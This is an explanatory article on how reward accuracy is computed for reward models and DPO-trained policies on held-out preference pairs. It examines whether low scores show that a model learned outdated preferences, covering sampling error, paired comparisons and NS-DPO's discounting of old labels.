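# Reward accuracy on held-out preference pairs: how it is measured and what a low score shows about outdated preferences

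## Preference labels, reward models and preferences that change

Reward accuracy is the share of test pairs on which a model that has learned from people's preferences gives the preferred response the higher reward. Each pair has two responses to the same prompt and a label marking which one people preferred. "Held-out" pairs are kept out of training so that the model cannot do well by memorising them.

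Reward accuracy on held-out preference pairs is usually a routine check that training worked. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) trained language models on preference labels of different ages, tested them only on recent labels, and took low scores as evidence that some models had learned outdated preferences. Judging that inference requires knowing where the labels come from and what a reward is.

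### Preference pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label that marks the preferred response. Suppose the prompt asks how to sleep better. One response is a single sentence about regular bedtimes, and the other is a formatted plan with headings and a list of things to do tonight. Someone reads both and picks one, and the label records the choice but usually not the reasons for it.

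Developers train on such pairs because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. They also pay people to write some example answers, but telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this as a central reason the data work so well. Comparing answers is also easier than grading them. A reader who cannot decide whether an answer deserves a 7 or an 8 can often tell immediately which of two answers is more accurate.

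A preference label shows only that the labeller judged one response better than the other, and both may be wrong. Some labellers mark their choice on a scale with up to eight steps, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, but developers commonly reduce this to a binary choice before training.

Companies hire annotators to label preferences, following long written instructions. Chat products also sometimes show a user two answers and ask which is better. Increasingly, another language model does the labelling. Lambert puts the price of one human label in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and the price of an AI label at less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, he considers human labels noisy but not very biased, and AI labels consistent but systematically biased. Most of the popular public datasets for DPO, one of the training methods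 described below, now use AI labels. The response that "people preferred" in a definition is therefore often the one that a human or AI labeller preferred.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn from pairs, developers need a link between labels and numbers. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every response a reward, a number that stands for how much people would like it. The probability that a labeller prefers response A to response B then depends on the difference between the two rewards:

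$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the difference is 1 and the probability that A is preferred is about 0.73, so about 73 out of 100 labels on this pair should favour A. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95.

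Training starts from known labels and adjusts the rewards to make those labels as probable as possible. It does this by minimising a loss, which for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual label. If A has a reward of 2 and B has a reward of 1, the loss is 0.31 when the label favours A and 1.31 when it favours B. Pairs that the model ranks against the label therefore have more influence on the result.

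*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, proves that adding the same constant to all the rewards for a prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged. Rewards of 102 and 101, for example, give the same probabilities as 2 and 1. A single reward therefore has no absolute meaning. Zhao concludes that developers should judge a reward model by its reward accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration (whether responses it favours with 73% probability win about 73% of the time) and the behaviour it leads to.

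In this example, the Bradley-Terry model treats the 27 labels for B as chance variation around a fixed pair of rewards, not as mistakes. If some labellers chose B because opinion had changed since the other labels were collected, the formula cannot represent that change.

### From pairs to a trained assistant

Developers use two main methods to train an assistant on preference pairs. Both start from a language model that can already follow instructions. That model also serves as the reference model, against which developers measure how far preference training has changed the assistant.

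The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a separate reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, by fitting it to the preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. Then they train the policy, the language model that users will talk to. The policy generates responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. OpenAI established this procedure with InstructGPT in 2022.

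A penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model throughout. The reward model was trained on only certain kinds of text, and its scores become unreliable on text that is very different. Without the penalty, Zhao explains, the policy can collapse onto a narrow set of responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, attributes both the power and the fragility of RLHF to its use of rewards from human judgment or a learned stand-in for it.

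The second route is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It starts from the same goal, high reward with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. This goal has an exact mathematical solution, in which the policy's probabilities determine the difference in reward between any two responses to a prompt. Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry formula makes it possible to train the policy directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Training widens the gap in log-probability between the preferred and the rejected response, relative to the reference model's gap.

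A DPO-trained policy has an implicit reward, which measures how far training has raised a response's probability above the reference model's. Researchers can therefore compute reward accuracy for DPO-trained policies as well as for separate reward models. DPO takes less compute and is simpler to run, and developers have used it for well-known open models such as Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3. Lambert thinks the choice among DPO and its variants matters far less than the starting model and the data. If he is right, the age of the data deserves at least as much attention as the choice of algorithm.

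### Preferences that change

Preference drift is a change over time in people's preferences between responses. For example, a woman asks an assistant for a quick dinner for four in January. It offers her recipes for roast chicken and lentil curry, and she picks the chicken. She becomes a vegetarian in March, and when she sees the same two recipes in June, she picks the curry. The preference dataset now contains two identical pairs with opposite labels, each correct when she gave it.

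Son and colleagues list new information, social influence, cultural trends, and changes in who is being asked as causes of drift. As an example of new information, they cite research on how Americans' sense of the risk from Zika shifted during the outbreak. A change in who is being asked can cause drift without anyone changing their mind. If a company moves its labelling from one country to another, the majority preference in its data may change overnight. Lambert points to a smaller effect, in which judging many examples in a row can shift a person's preferences, although the usual methods treat each judgment as independent.

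It is less clear how fast preferences change. Lambert writes that they drift constantly throughout life. *PEARL* (2026), which proposes a method for selectively forgetting outdated preferences, instead describes a period of rapid change, after a move or the discovery of a new interest, followed by a settled state. It excludes endless drift at a constant rate as unrealistic. If preferences settle, old labels go out of date at particular moments and recent ones stay accurate for a while, but if preferences never settle, every label is slightly out of date by the time a model is trained on it.

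Stationary training methods, which include the usual forms of RLHF and DPO, ignore when each label was given. In the dinner example, a stationary method would fit the one vote for chicken and the one for curry best by giving both dishes equal rewards. The trained model would then put the chance that she prefers the curry at 50%, although in June she would choose it every time. Son and colleagues describe the general effect as label noise. A stationary method cannot distinguish a real change of preference from careless labelling.

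*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) observes that most RLHF pipelines train a single reward model on everyone's labels together, although preferences are "neither homogeneous nor static". *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) finds the problem at an earlier stage, when developers collect the labels by having annotators compare two answers quickly and on the spot. If someone likes a piece of advice on Monday but regrets following it by Friday, the dataset contains only Monday's label. Adding a date to that label would not reveal the change, because nobody asked the person again.

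When labels do have dates, a method can use them. Son and colleagues let the reward depend on time, so the same response may have one reward in January and another in June, and they aim to learn the current rewards. Their method, non-stationary direct preference optimization (NS-DPO), is ordinary DPO except that it gives pairs less weight in the loss the older they are.

### The claim about low scores

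Son and colleagues presented NS-DPO at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. To test it on language models, they built datasets in which preferences changed on a known schedule, with the training labels spread over 100 time steps. In some datasets, the labels switched from old to new preferences at a single step, the change point, and all the test labels followed the new preferences. When the change point came late, the training data held many old labels and few new ones. The stationary methods then scored well below NS-DPO if the share of pairs with changed labels was also high.

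Son and colleagues explain that stationary methods learn the old preferences because most of the training labels reflect them. They write that these methods' low accuracy on the test pairs "demonstrates this empirically".

The first step describes a plausible mechanism. The second treats a low score as evidence that this mechanism was at work, which is harder to support. Low reward accuracy shows that the model's ranking disagrees with many of the recent labels, but not what the ranking agrees with instead. A model would disagree with recent labels if it had faithfully learned the old preferences, but also if it had learned very little. The researchers knew that preferences had changed in their experiments because they had arranged the change themselves. A developer who sees a low score on this year's labels generally does not know whether preferences have changed.

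Son and colleagues describe the low performance of the "baseline" algorithms, meaning existing methods run for comparison. In the language-model experiments, the baselines are ordinary DPO, IPO (a variant of DPO designed to reduce overfitting) and tDPO (which adds the time step to the prompt). DPO and IPO are stationary, but tDPO is not strictly stationary because the model receives the date as input.

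Chance level is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 50% when there are two responses to choose from. A baseline method can score low compared with a competing method and still be above chance. On one group of datasets, where opinions drifted gradually from those of one country to those of another, the stationary baselines reached about 55% and NS-DPO more than 60%. Random guessing does not produce a score far below 50% on a large test set. To score that low, a model would have to rank pairs in the opposite order to the recent labels with some consistency.

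Does a low score on recent labels show that a model has learned outdated preferences, and does a high score show that it has learned the preferences people hold now?

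## How reward accuracy is computed

### With a separate reward model

To test a separate reward model on a held-out pair, an evaluator runs it twice, once on the prompt with the preferred response and once on the prompt with the rejected one. If the preferred response gets the higher reward, the pair counts as correct. Reward accuracy is the share of correct pairs:

$$\text{reward accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,r(x_i, y_i^{+}) > r(x_i, y_i^{-})\,\big]$$

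N is the number of test pairs, x is a prompt, y⁺ and y⁻ are its preferred and rejected responses, and r is the reward. **1**[...] equals 1 when the inequality in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) scored more than 80 models this way in *RewardBench*. Only the order of the two rewards matters. If the preferred plan for better sleep gets 1.3 and the single sentence about bedtimes gets 0.9, the pair counts as correct, as it would if they got -4.0 and -4.1. Evaluators can therefore compare models whose rewards are on different scales.

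### With a DPO-trained policy

For a DPO-trained policy, evaluators calculate the reward from probabilities. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the formula from the goal that DPO shares with RLHF: high reward, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The policy π that best meets this goal gives a response y the probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\tau}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

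In words, it takes the reference model's probability and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. The constant τ (tau) sets the strength of the penalty. When τ is large, the policy stays close to the reference model. Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities of all possible responses to the prompt add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives the implicit reward:

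$$r(x,y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \tau \log Z(x)$$

The first term is easy to compute. A language model gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) in turn, and the log-probability of a whole response is the sum of the logarithms. The second term is out of reach in practice, because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could possibly write. But it depends only on the prompt, and the two responses in a pair share a prompt. Subtracting one reward from the other removes it:

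$$r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-}) = \tau \log \frac{\pi(y^{+} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+} \mid x)} - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y^{-} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-} \mid x)}$$

This difference is the reward margin, and the pair counts as correct if the margin is positive. An evaluator computes the margin from four log-probabilities, one for each response under the policy and one for each under the reference model.

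The prompt term cancels only within a pair. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) discusses a method that trains on single responses and therefore has to learn this term explicitly. For the same reason, evaluators cannot use the first term alone to compare answers to different prompts. A value of 0.8 for a dinner recipe and 0.3 for sleep advice does not mean that the recipe is the better answer.

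τ affects training, but changing it afterwards cannot change the score, because it multiplies both sides of the comparison by the same positive number. Son and colleagues used 0.1 for all their language models. Changing the reference model can turn a correct pair into an incorrect one. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues could score DPO-trained models only when the reference model was available.

NS-DPO gives older pairs less weight during training, but its reward accuracy is computed the same way as for ordinary DPO. The implicit reward has the same form, and every test pair counts equally.

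### Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy

Ranking accuracy leaves the reference model out. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, define it as the share of pairs on which the policy gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. The two measures can disagree about the same pair, as in this example with τ = 0.1:

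| | Preferred response | Rejected response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy log-probability | -42 | -40 | -2 |
| Reference log-probability | -45 | -41 | -4 |
| Log ratio (policy minus reference) | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| Implicit reward, without the prompt term | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.2 |

The reward margin is +0.2, so the pair counts as correct for reward accuracy. It counts as incorrect for ranking accuracy because the policy gives the rejected response a log-probability 2 higher than the preferred one, which makes it about 7 times as probable. Under the reference model, the rejected response was about 55 times as probable, so training moved the policy toward the preferred response but not far enough to reverse the order.

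A pair can also be incorrect for reward accuracy even though the policy ranks it correctly. Suppose the reference model's log-probabilities are -38 for the preferred response and -43 for the rejected one, and the trained policy's are -40 and -42. The policy still gives the preferred response the higher probability, but training lowered that response's log-probability by 2 and raised the rejected one's by 1, so the reward margin is -0.3. Training on old labels could produce this pattern if the reference model already leaned towards the newer preference.

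Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy the more important of the two in practice, because users receive responses drawn from the policy's probabilities, not from its ratio to a reference model. However, they do not recommend it as a measure of a model's quality. They found it was below 60% for most of the released models they tested.

Reward accuracy is a better measure than ranking accuracy for studying outdated training labels, because it reflects what preference training changed. A policy can have low ranking accuracy simply because its reference model started far from people's preferences, even if every training label was new. The policy's own probabilities show which response users are more likely to get.

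In RLHF, reward accuracy describes the reward model, while ranking accuracy describes the policy trained with it.

### What a single score leaves out

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) emphasises that accuracy depends only on how a model orders the responses, not on how far apart their rewards are. A margin of 0.01 between the rewards (a preference probability of just over 50%) counts as much as a margin of 3 (95%). A firmly learned old preference therefore lowers the score by the same amount as a near-tie that the model orders wrongly.

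A pair can also have a positive margin when training made the preferred response less probable. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used implementation of DPO, training typically increases the margin by making the rejected response less probable. If the log-probability of the preferred response falls by 1 and that of the rejected response falls by 4, the margin at τ = 0.1 is +0.3 and the pair counts as correct. Hugging Face's software records the average margin and the log-probabilities separately from the accuracy, so developers can check whether the preferred responses became less probable.

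Small margins might also make scores harder to reproduce. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a reward model that scored 42.9%, 47.6% and 48.0% on the same test when a user changed only the batch size, the number of texts the software processes at once, which should make no difference. Some of the variation came from software faults, such as cutting off the end of a text, and the developers reduced it by changing how they prepared the input. They still expect errors of 1 to 3% on most results. They also suggest that models with larger margins are less sensitive to such noise, but their reruns offer little support for this. Three models with average margins of about 2.6, 0.8 and -0.2 all moved by roughly one percentage point between batch sizes.

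The formula above counts a tie as an error because it requires the preferred response to have a strictly higher reward. Chen and colleagues use a definition of ranking accuracy that counts equal probabilities as correct. In Stanford AIMS's *RewardBench*, a database of individual test results, ties have a value of 0.5 and make up less than 1% of rows. A model that gives every response the same reward would score 0% under the first rule, 100% under the second and 50% under the third.

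Ties are usually rare, except at the start of DPO training, when the policy is typically identical to the reference model. Every log ratio is then zero, so every pair is a tie. Under the strict rule, which counts ties as incorrect, reward accuracy starts at 0%, even though the model has not learned anything wrong.

A model's reward accuracy can vary widely with the prompts and responses in the test pairs. Tülu 2 DPO 70B, an open DPO-trained model, scored 97.5% on the chat section of the benchmark by Lambert and colleagues but 52.8% on a group of older preference test sets, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. A benchmark's overall score also depends on how its makers weight the parts. Lambert and colleagues gave the older test sets half the weight of each other section, partly because they considered those sets noisy.

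Even a good reward model can score below chance on some pairs. *RM-Bench* (2024) includes pairs in which the style of the responses misleads the model about their substance. One of the leading reward models of the time scored 46.6% on these pairs, for reasons unrelated to preference drift.

Razin and colleagues also point out that benchmark accuracy may be misleading about how well a reward model performs during RLHF, when it scores the current policy's responses to the training prompts. A benchmark usually contains other prompts and responses by other models. For detecting drift, the share of test pairs on which people's preferences have changed is just as important. If preferences have changed on only 5% of the pairs, a model that learned only the old preferences can still score very well.

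Each additional token lowers a response's probability. If the average token has a log-probability of -0.5, an 80-token response totals -40 and a 200-token response totals -100. Preferred responses are usually longer, so this reduces ranking accuracy. Chen and colleagues also calculated a version that divides each response's log-probability by its length, which raised accuracy for four released models from 40-42% to 53-54%. They doubt that the adjusted figure means much in practice, because it is unclear how to generate text from length-adjusted probabilities.

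Reward accuracy avoids much of this problem because the calculation subtracts the reference model's log-probability, which also falls with length. Some of the effect remains because the log ratio is a sum over tokens, so small changes add up in a long response. If training raises the log-probability of each token by 0.01 in a 200-token response and by 0.02 in an 80-token response, the log ratios are 2.0 and 1.6. The longer response gets the higher implicit reward, although each of its tokens gained less. Hugging Face's software offers a version of the training loss that divides by length to address this bias.

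### Chance level

Chance level is 50% for pairs, but it falls when there are more responses to choose from. Most of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has one correct response among four, so chance is 25%. If the model has to put four responses in exactly the right order, chance is 1 in 24, or about 4%. A score of 45% is therefore below chance on pairs but well above chance on a choice among four.

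Scores on the two kinds of test are hard to compare even after allowing for chance. To pick the right response out of four, a model has to rank it above the other three. If it won each of those comparisons 80% of the time, independently, it would succeed on about 51% of the prompts (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

Preferred responses are usually longer, so the rule "choose the longer one" will often beat the 50% expected by chance. A score above 50% therefore does not prove that a model has learned much about what people want. Disagreement among labellers keeps the highest achievable score below 100% on many test sets.

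### Sampling error

A test set is a sample. Another set of pairs from the same source would give a somewhat different score, even if the model and the labels were equally good. For items that are either right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the standard error, the typical size of this variation:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

Here p is the measured accuracy as a fraction. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. Son and colleagues used test sets of different sizes: 100 pairs in their synthetic experiments, 500 in the datasets based on UltraFeedback (a public collection of prompts and responses) and 2,000 in those based on another public dataset, Helpful and Harmless. For a model that scores 55%, the intervals would be:

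| Test pairs | 95% interval around 55% | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | 45.2% to 64.8% |
| 500 | ±4.4 points | 50.6% to 59.4% |
| 2,000 | ±2.2 points | 52.8% to 57.2% |

An accuracy of 55% is consistent with guessing when measured on 100 pairs, and only just distinguishable from guessing on 500. Halving the width of the confidence interval takes four times as many pairs.

Repeating the training does not remove the error that comes from the choice of held-out pairs. Researchers often train a model several times with different random seeds and report the average, as Son and colleagues did with 10 seeds in their synthetic experiments. Wang (2025) explains in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that variation between runs on one set of questions does not include the variation from choosing those questions. If every run uses the same 500 pairs, the scores may agree closely and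 still all be a few points too high.

The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, but in preference data they often are not. According to Lambert's textbook, labellers for InstructGPT ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Nine responses make 36 pairs, and a model that misinterprets the prompt may get many of them wrong together. Calculating the standard error from groups of related items corrects for this. Miller did so for a reading test with many questions about each passage, and the standard error was about three times as large as the simple formula gave.

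*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing (2026), who found that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small. Even a correct confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for unrepresentative prompts or mistaken labels.

### Comparing two models on the same pairs

Claims about outdated preferences usually depend on comparing methods, such as NS-DPO and stationary DPO. Suppose model A scores 60% and model B scores 55%, each on 500 pairs. If the models had separate test sets, the standard error of the difference would combine both models' standard errors. The 95% interval for the difference would be 5 ± 6.1 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

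When both models are tested on the same pairs, the evaluator can measure the difference more precisely by comparing them pair by pair. Pairs that both models get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing to the difference. Suppose that A alone is right on 50 pairs, B alone is right on 25, and the models agree on the other 425. The difference is still 5 points, but the interval shrinks to ±3.4 and no longer includes zero. If A alone is right on 125 pairs and B alone on 100, the scores are again 60% and 55%, but the interval is ±5.9. Readers cannot tell which case applies from the two accuracy figures alone, so researchers need to publish the results for individual pairs or at least the interval for the difference.

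How much pairing helps depends on how similar the models are. In Wang's example of a coding test with 164 questions, two models scoring near 50% must differ by at least about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to detect the difference, but only about 8 for a paired one. Miller recommends paired comparisons whenever practical, since even unrelated models tend to do well or badly on the same questions.

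Preference drift can break that pattern. On pairs where the preferred response has changed, a model that learned the old preferences tends to be wrong where a model that learned the new ones is right. If most of the test set is made up of these pairs, the two models' results are negatively correlated, and the unpaired formula gives an interval that is too narrow. The paired calculation is correct in both cases.

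## Why training on pooled labels can keep old preferences

A stationary method can learn the old preference on changed pairs even when training works perfectly, because the old preference may fit the pooled labels best. How much this lowers the score depends on the share of test pairs that are changed pairs.

### How the majority of labels decides

Take one type of pair, such as roast chicken against lentil curry. A share α (alpha) of its labels is old and favours the chicken. The rest are new and favour the curry. If the model gives the new preference a probability p, its average loss on these labels is

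$$L(p) = -(1-\alpha)\log p - \alpha\log(1-p)$$

The loss is lowest where its derivative is zero:

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{p} = \frac{\alpha}{1-p} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-\alpha$$

When 80% of the labels are old, the best-fitting probability for the curry is 20%. That gives an average loss of 0.50, compared with 0.69 for a model that rates the dishes equally and 1.33 for one that gives the curry 80%. The reward margin at the best fit is log((1 - α)/α), where α is the share of old labels, or -1.39 here. The margin is negative whenever α exceeds one half, so an ideal stationary learner predicts the old choice. Reward accuracy depends only on the margin's sign, so the score is the same whether 51% or 99% of the labels are old.

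Each minority label does have more influence than each majority label. When p is 20%, each label for the curry pushes the margin up with a strength of 0.8, the probability that the model gave to the chicken, while each label for the chicken pushes it down with a strength of 0.2. Out of 100 labels, 20 × 0.8 = 16 push up and 80 × 0.2 = 16 push down, so the margin stops moving.

DPO minimises the same loss, but the policy it produces can be far more one-sided than the labels. At τ = 0.1, a margin of -1.39 means a difference of -13.9 between the log ratios. If the reference model gave both recipes the same probability, the ideal DPO policy would make the chicken recipe about a million times as probable as the curry, although a fifth of the labels favoured the curry. Halpern, Micha and colleagues warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that a weak penalty can magnify small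 errors in the reward in this way.

The threshold of one half applies when old and new labels are equally one-sided. If only 60% of the old labels favoured the chicken but 95% of the new ones favour the curry, the share of pooled labels favouring the curry is 0.40α + 0.95(1 - α). Old labels would have to make up about 82% of the total for the model to predict the chicken.

Real reward models may also predict larger reward differences than this calculation suggests. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that, even after training on every annotator's labels, reward models predicted similar reward differences for pairs where annotators disagreed and pairs with high agreement. A large reward difference is therefore weak evidence that the training labels agreed.

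### The date as missing information

A stationary method averages old and new labels because it does not receive their dates. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's labels but is not part of the model's input, and includes the date of a comparison as an example. In another example, a college-admissions assistant learns to give less information about a grant for low-income students because most of the customers who provide feedback have high incomes. Old preferences can prevail in the same way when old labels outnumber new ones.

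A model trained with tDPO does receive the date, so in principle it could learn one preference for early dates and another for late ones. But Son and colleagues test on pairs from a later time step than any training pair, so the model also has to extend the latest preference to a date it was not trained on. In their experiments, tDPO did little better than ordinary DPO.

Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent projects reduce several labels on a pair to a single majority vote before training. If 60% of a pair's labels express the old preference and 40% express the new one, the vote keeps only the old preference, and reweighting the voted labels later cannot recover the new one.

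### From the share of changed pairs to a test score

The test set contains changed pairs, a share ρ (rho) of the total, and unchanged pairs. Overall accuracy is the weighted average of the accuracies on the two groups:

$$\text{accuracy} = (1-\rho)\times\text{accuracy on unchanged pairs} + \rho\times\text{accuracy on changed pairs}$$

A model that has learned the old preferences perfectly gets every unchanged pair right and every changed pair wrong, so it scores 1 - ρ. An imperfect learner of the old preferences scores differently, because with only two responses, a mistake about the old preference on a changed pair is a correct answer about the new one. If the model predicts the old preference correctly on 80% of pairs in each group, it gets 80% of the unchanged pairs and 20% of the changed pairs right:

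| Share of changed pairs (ρ) | Old preferences learned perfectly | Old preferences learned with 80% accuracy | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 26% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 68% | 50% |

A score of 50% doesn't necessarily mean that a model is guessing. If ρ, the share of pairs whose preference has changed, is 0.5, then a model that learned the old preferences perfectly, one that learned them partly, and one that guesses at random all score 50%. If ρ is 0.9, the better a model has learned the old preferences, the lower it scores. If ρ is 0.2, a model can score 80% even though it is wrong about every pair that changed.

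If ρ is known, the formula gives a range for the model's accuracy on the changed pairs. A model that scores 20% when ρ is 0.9 must be right on between 11% and 22% of them, whatever its accuracy on the unchanged pairs. If it scores 55% when ρ is 0.7, the range is 36% to 79%. If it scores 80% when ρ is 0.2, the range is 0% to 100%, because the model could be right on every unchanged pair and no changed pair, or on 75% of the unchanged pairs and every changed pair.

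### What the prediction assumes

The prediction of 1 - ρ requires a model with enough capacity to fit the majority preference on every type of pair. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives an example in which a linear reward lacks this capacity. Three responses differ in a single feature, with values of 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. With one feature, it can only rise or fall from 0 to 2, so it can produce just two of the six possible rankings and cannot rank the middle response first, however many labels it is trained on.

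*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge et al., 2024) showed that a linear reward fitted to preference labels can rank a pair against the majority, or even against a unanimous preference, and that it can rank against the majority even when all pairs are compared equally often. Halpern and colleagues explain that the reward differences for all pairs depend on the same weights, so closely fitting the comparisons that most affect the loss can reverse the order of another pair. Developers often train the features along with the final layer, which makes the model more flexible than this linear case.

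Even with unlimited capacity, the majority argument is exact only when each prompt has two responses. For prompts with more, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if all pairs are equally likely to be compared, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, which is a response's average probability of winning against the alternatives. Suppose the dinner example also includes a bean salad. The old labels, 60% of the total, rank chicken first, curry second and salad third. The new labels rank curry first, salad second and chicken third. Chicken beats each of the other dishes in 60% of comparisons. Curry beats chicken in 40% and salad in 100%, an average of 70%, so the model gives curry the highest reward and learns the new preference over chicken, although most labels on that pair are old. If the 60% were new labels and the 40% were old, the model would keep the old preference for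 curry over chicken, although most labels on that pair would be new.

The model must also be able to identify the pairs on which preferences have changed. Suppose people used to prefer the longer answer on every pair but now prefer the shorter one on medical questions, which make up 60% of the pairs. If 30% of the labels are old, 70% of the labels on medical questions favour the shorter answer. A model that can identify medical questions learns the new preference. A model that uses only length still scores longer answers higher on every pair, because only 42% of all labels (0.6 × 0.7) favour the shorter answer. Its accuracy on recent labels is 40%, even though most of its training labels were new.

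In their language-model experiments on the UltraFeedback and Helpful and Harmless datasets, Son and colleagues assigned each training pair to one random time step, so each pair had either an old label or a new one. The contradictions were therefore between similar pairs, which makes a model's predictions on held-out pairs especially dependent on which training pairs it treats as similar.

This should make accuracy fall more gradually than the sharp threshold at one half suggests. If a model predicted the majority label among 10 similar training pairs, each with a 65% chance of having an old label, the old labels would be the majority about 75% of the time and the new ones about 10%, with ties otherwise. If ties were split evenly, the model would get about 17% of the changed pairs right, compared with the 0% that the majority argument predicts.

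Finally, using one value of ρ for the whole experiment assumes that changed pairs are equally common in training and testing. The score formula uses the share in the test set. If 90% of the training pairs had changed but only 20% of the test pairs had, a perfect learner of the old preferences would score 80%.

### Giving old labels less weight

In the NS-DPO loss, the weight of each pair shrinks exponentially with age:

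$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NS}} = -\sum_{i}\gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log\sigma(m_i)$$

Here m is the implicit reward margin of pair i, t is the time step of its label, T is the current time step and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. As γ approaches 1, the loss approaches the ordinary DPO loss. With 100 training steps, T = 101 and γ = 0.95, a label from step 100 has a weight of 1, one from step 87 about 0.51, and one from step 1 about 0.006.

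If every step has the same number of labels, the last k steps carry a share of the total weight equal to

$$\frac{1-\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma^{100}}$$

New labels from the last 20 steps then carry about 65% of the weight, although they are only 20% of the labels. The formula p = 1 - α still holds if α is the old labels' share of the weight, so the best-fitting probability of the new preference rises from 20% to about 65%, and the predicted choice changes.

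A sliding window is a simpler alternative that drops every label older than a fixed number of steps and weights the rest equally. In *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, Garivier and Moulines (2008) analysed both approaches for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses an option and sees only that option's reward. They proved that when rewards change abruptly, both approaches come close to the best worst-case performance any method can guarantee.

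The table shows the new labels' share of the total weight under each approach:

| New labels come from | Equal weights | Discounting, γ = 0.95 | Window of 33 steps | Window of 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 20 steps | 20% | 65% | 61% | 40% |
| Last 35 steps | 35% | 84% | 100% | 70% |
| Last 50 steps | 50% | 93% | 100% | 100% |

A window removes all the old labels if it starts at or after the change. If it is more than twice as long as the time since the change, most of its labels are still old, as in the 50-step window when only the last 20 steps are new. Discounting never removes the old labels completely, but its result depends less on the exact date of the change. It can still fail if the change is very recent, because with γ = 0.95 it takes at least 14 steps of new labels to outweigh the old ones.

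In synthetic experiments by Son and colleagues, a well-chosen window eventually matched NS-DPO, but its performance was more sensitive to the setting.

### The cost of discounting

Discounting makes the estimate noisier because it relies on fewer labels. Russac, Vernade and Cappé (2019), in *Weighted Linear Bandits for Non-Stationary Environments*, who used the same kind of exponential weights, show that the variance of a weighted estimate depends on the squares of the weights. The number of equally weighted labels that would give about the same precision is

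$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where w is the weight of each label. For γ = 0.95 and 100 equal steps, this comes to about 39 steps' worth of labels. A training set of 10,000 pairs would be about as informative as 3,900 equally weighted pairs, and random errors would be about 1.6 times as large. With γ = 0.9, only about 19 steps' worth would remain. If preferences have not changed, the developer pays this cost for nothing.

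*An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) describes a trade-off in choosing the window, the number r of most recent examples the learner uses. Statistical error, from having too few labels, shrinks in proportion to 1/√r. Drift error, from including outdated examples, can grow in proportion to r. The best window balances the two. If drift becomes eight times slower, the best window is four times as long and the error bound halves.

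Son and colleagues split the error of NS-DPO in a similar way. They prove that its expected reward under current preferences falls short of the best policy's by at most the order of $d\,B^{1/2}n^{-1/4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the number of features, $B$ is a limit on the total drift, and $n$ is the number of labels. The proof assumes that the policy's log-probabilities are linear, up to normalisation, in a fixed set of bounded features, that $B$ is known, that the data cover all the features, and that the number of labels per time step stays within fixed limits.

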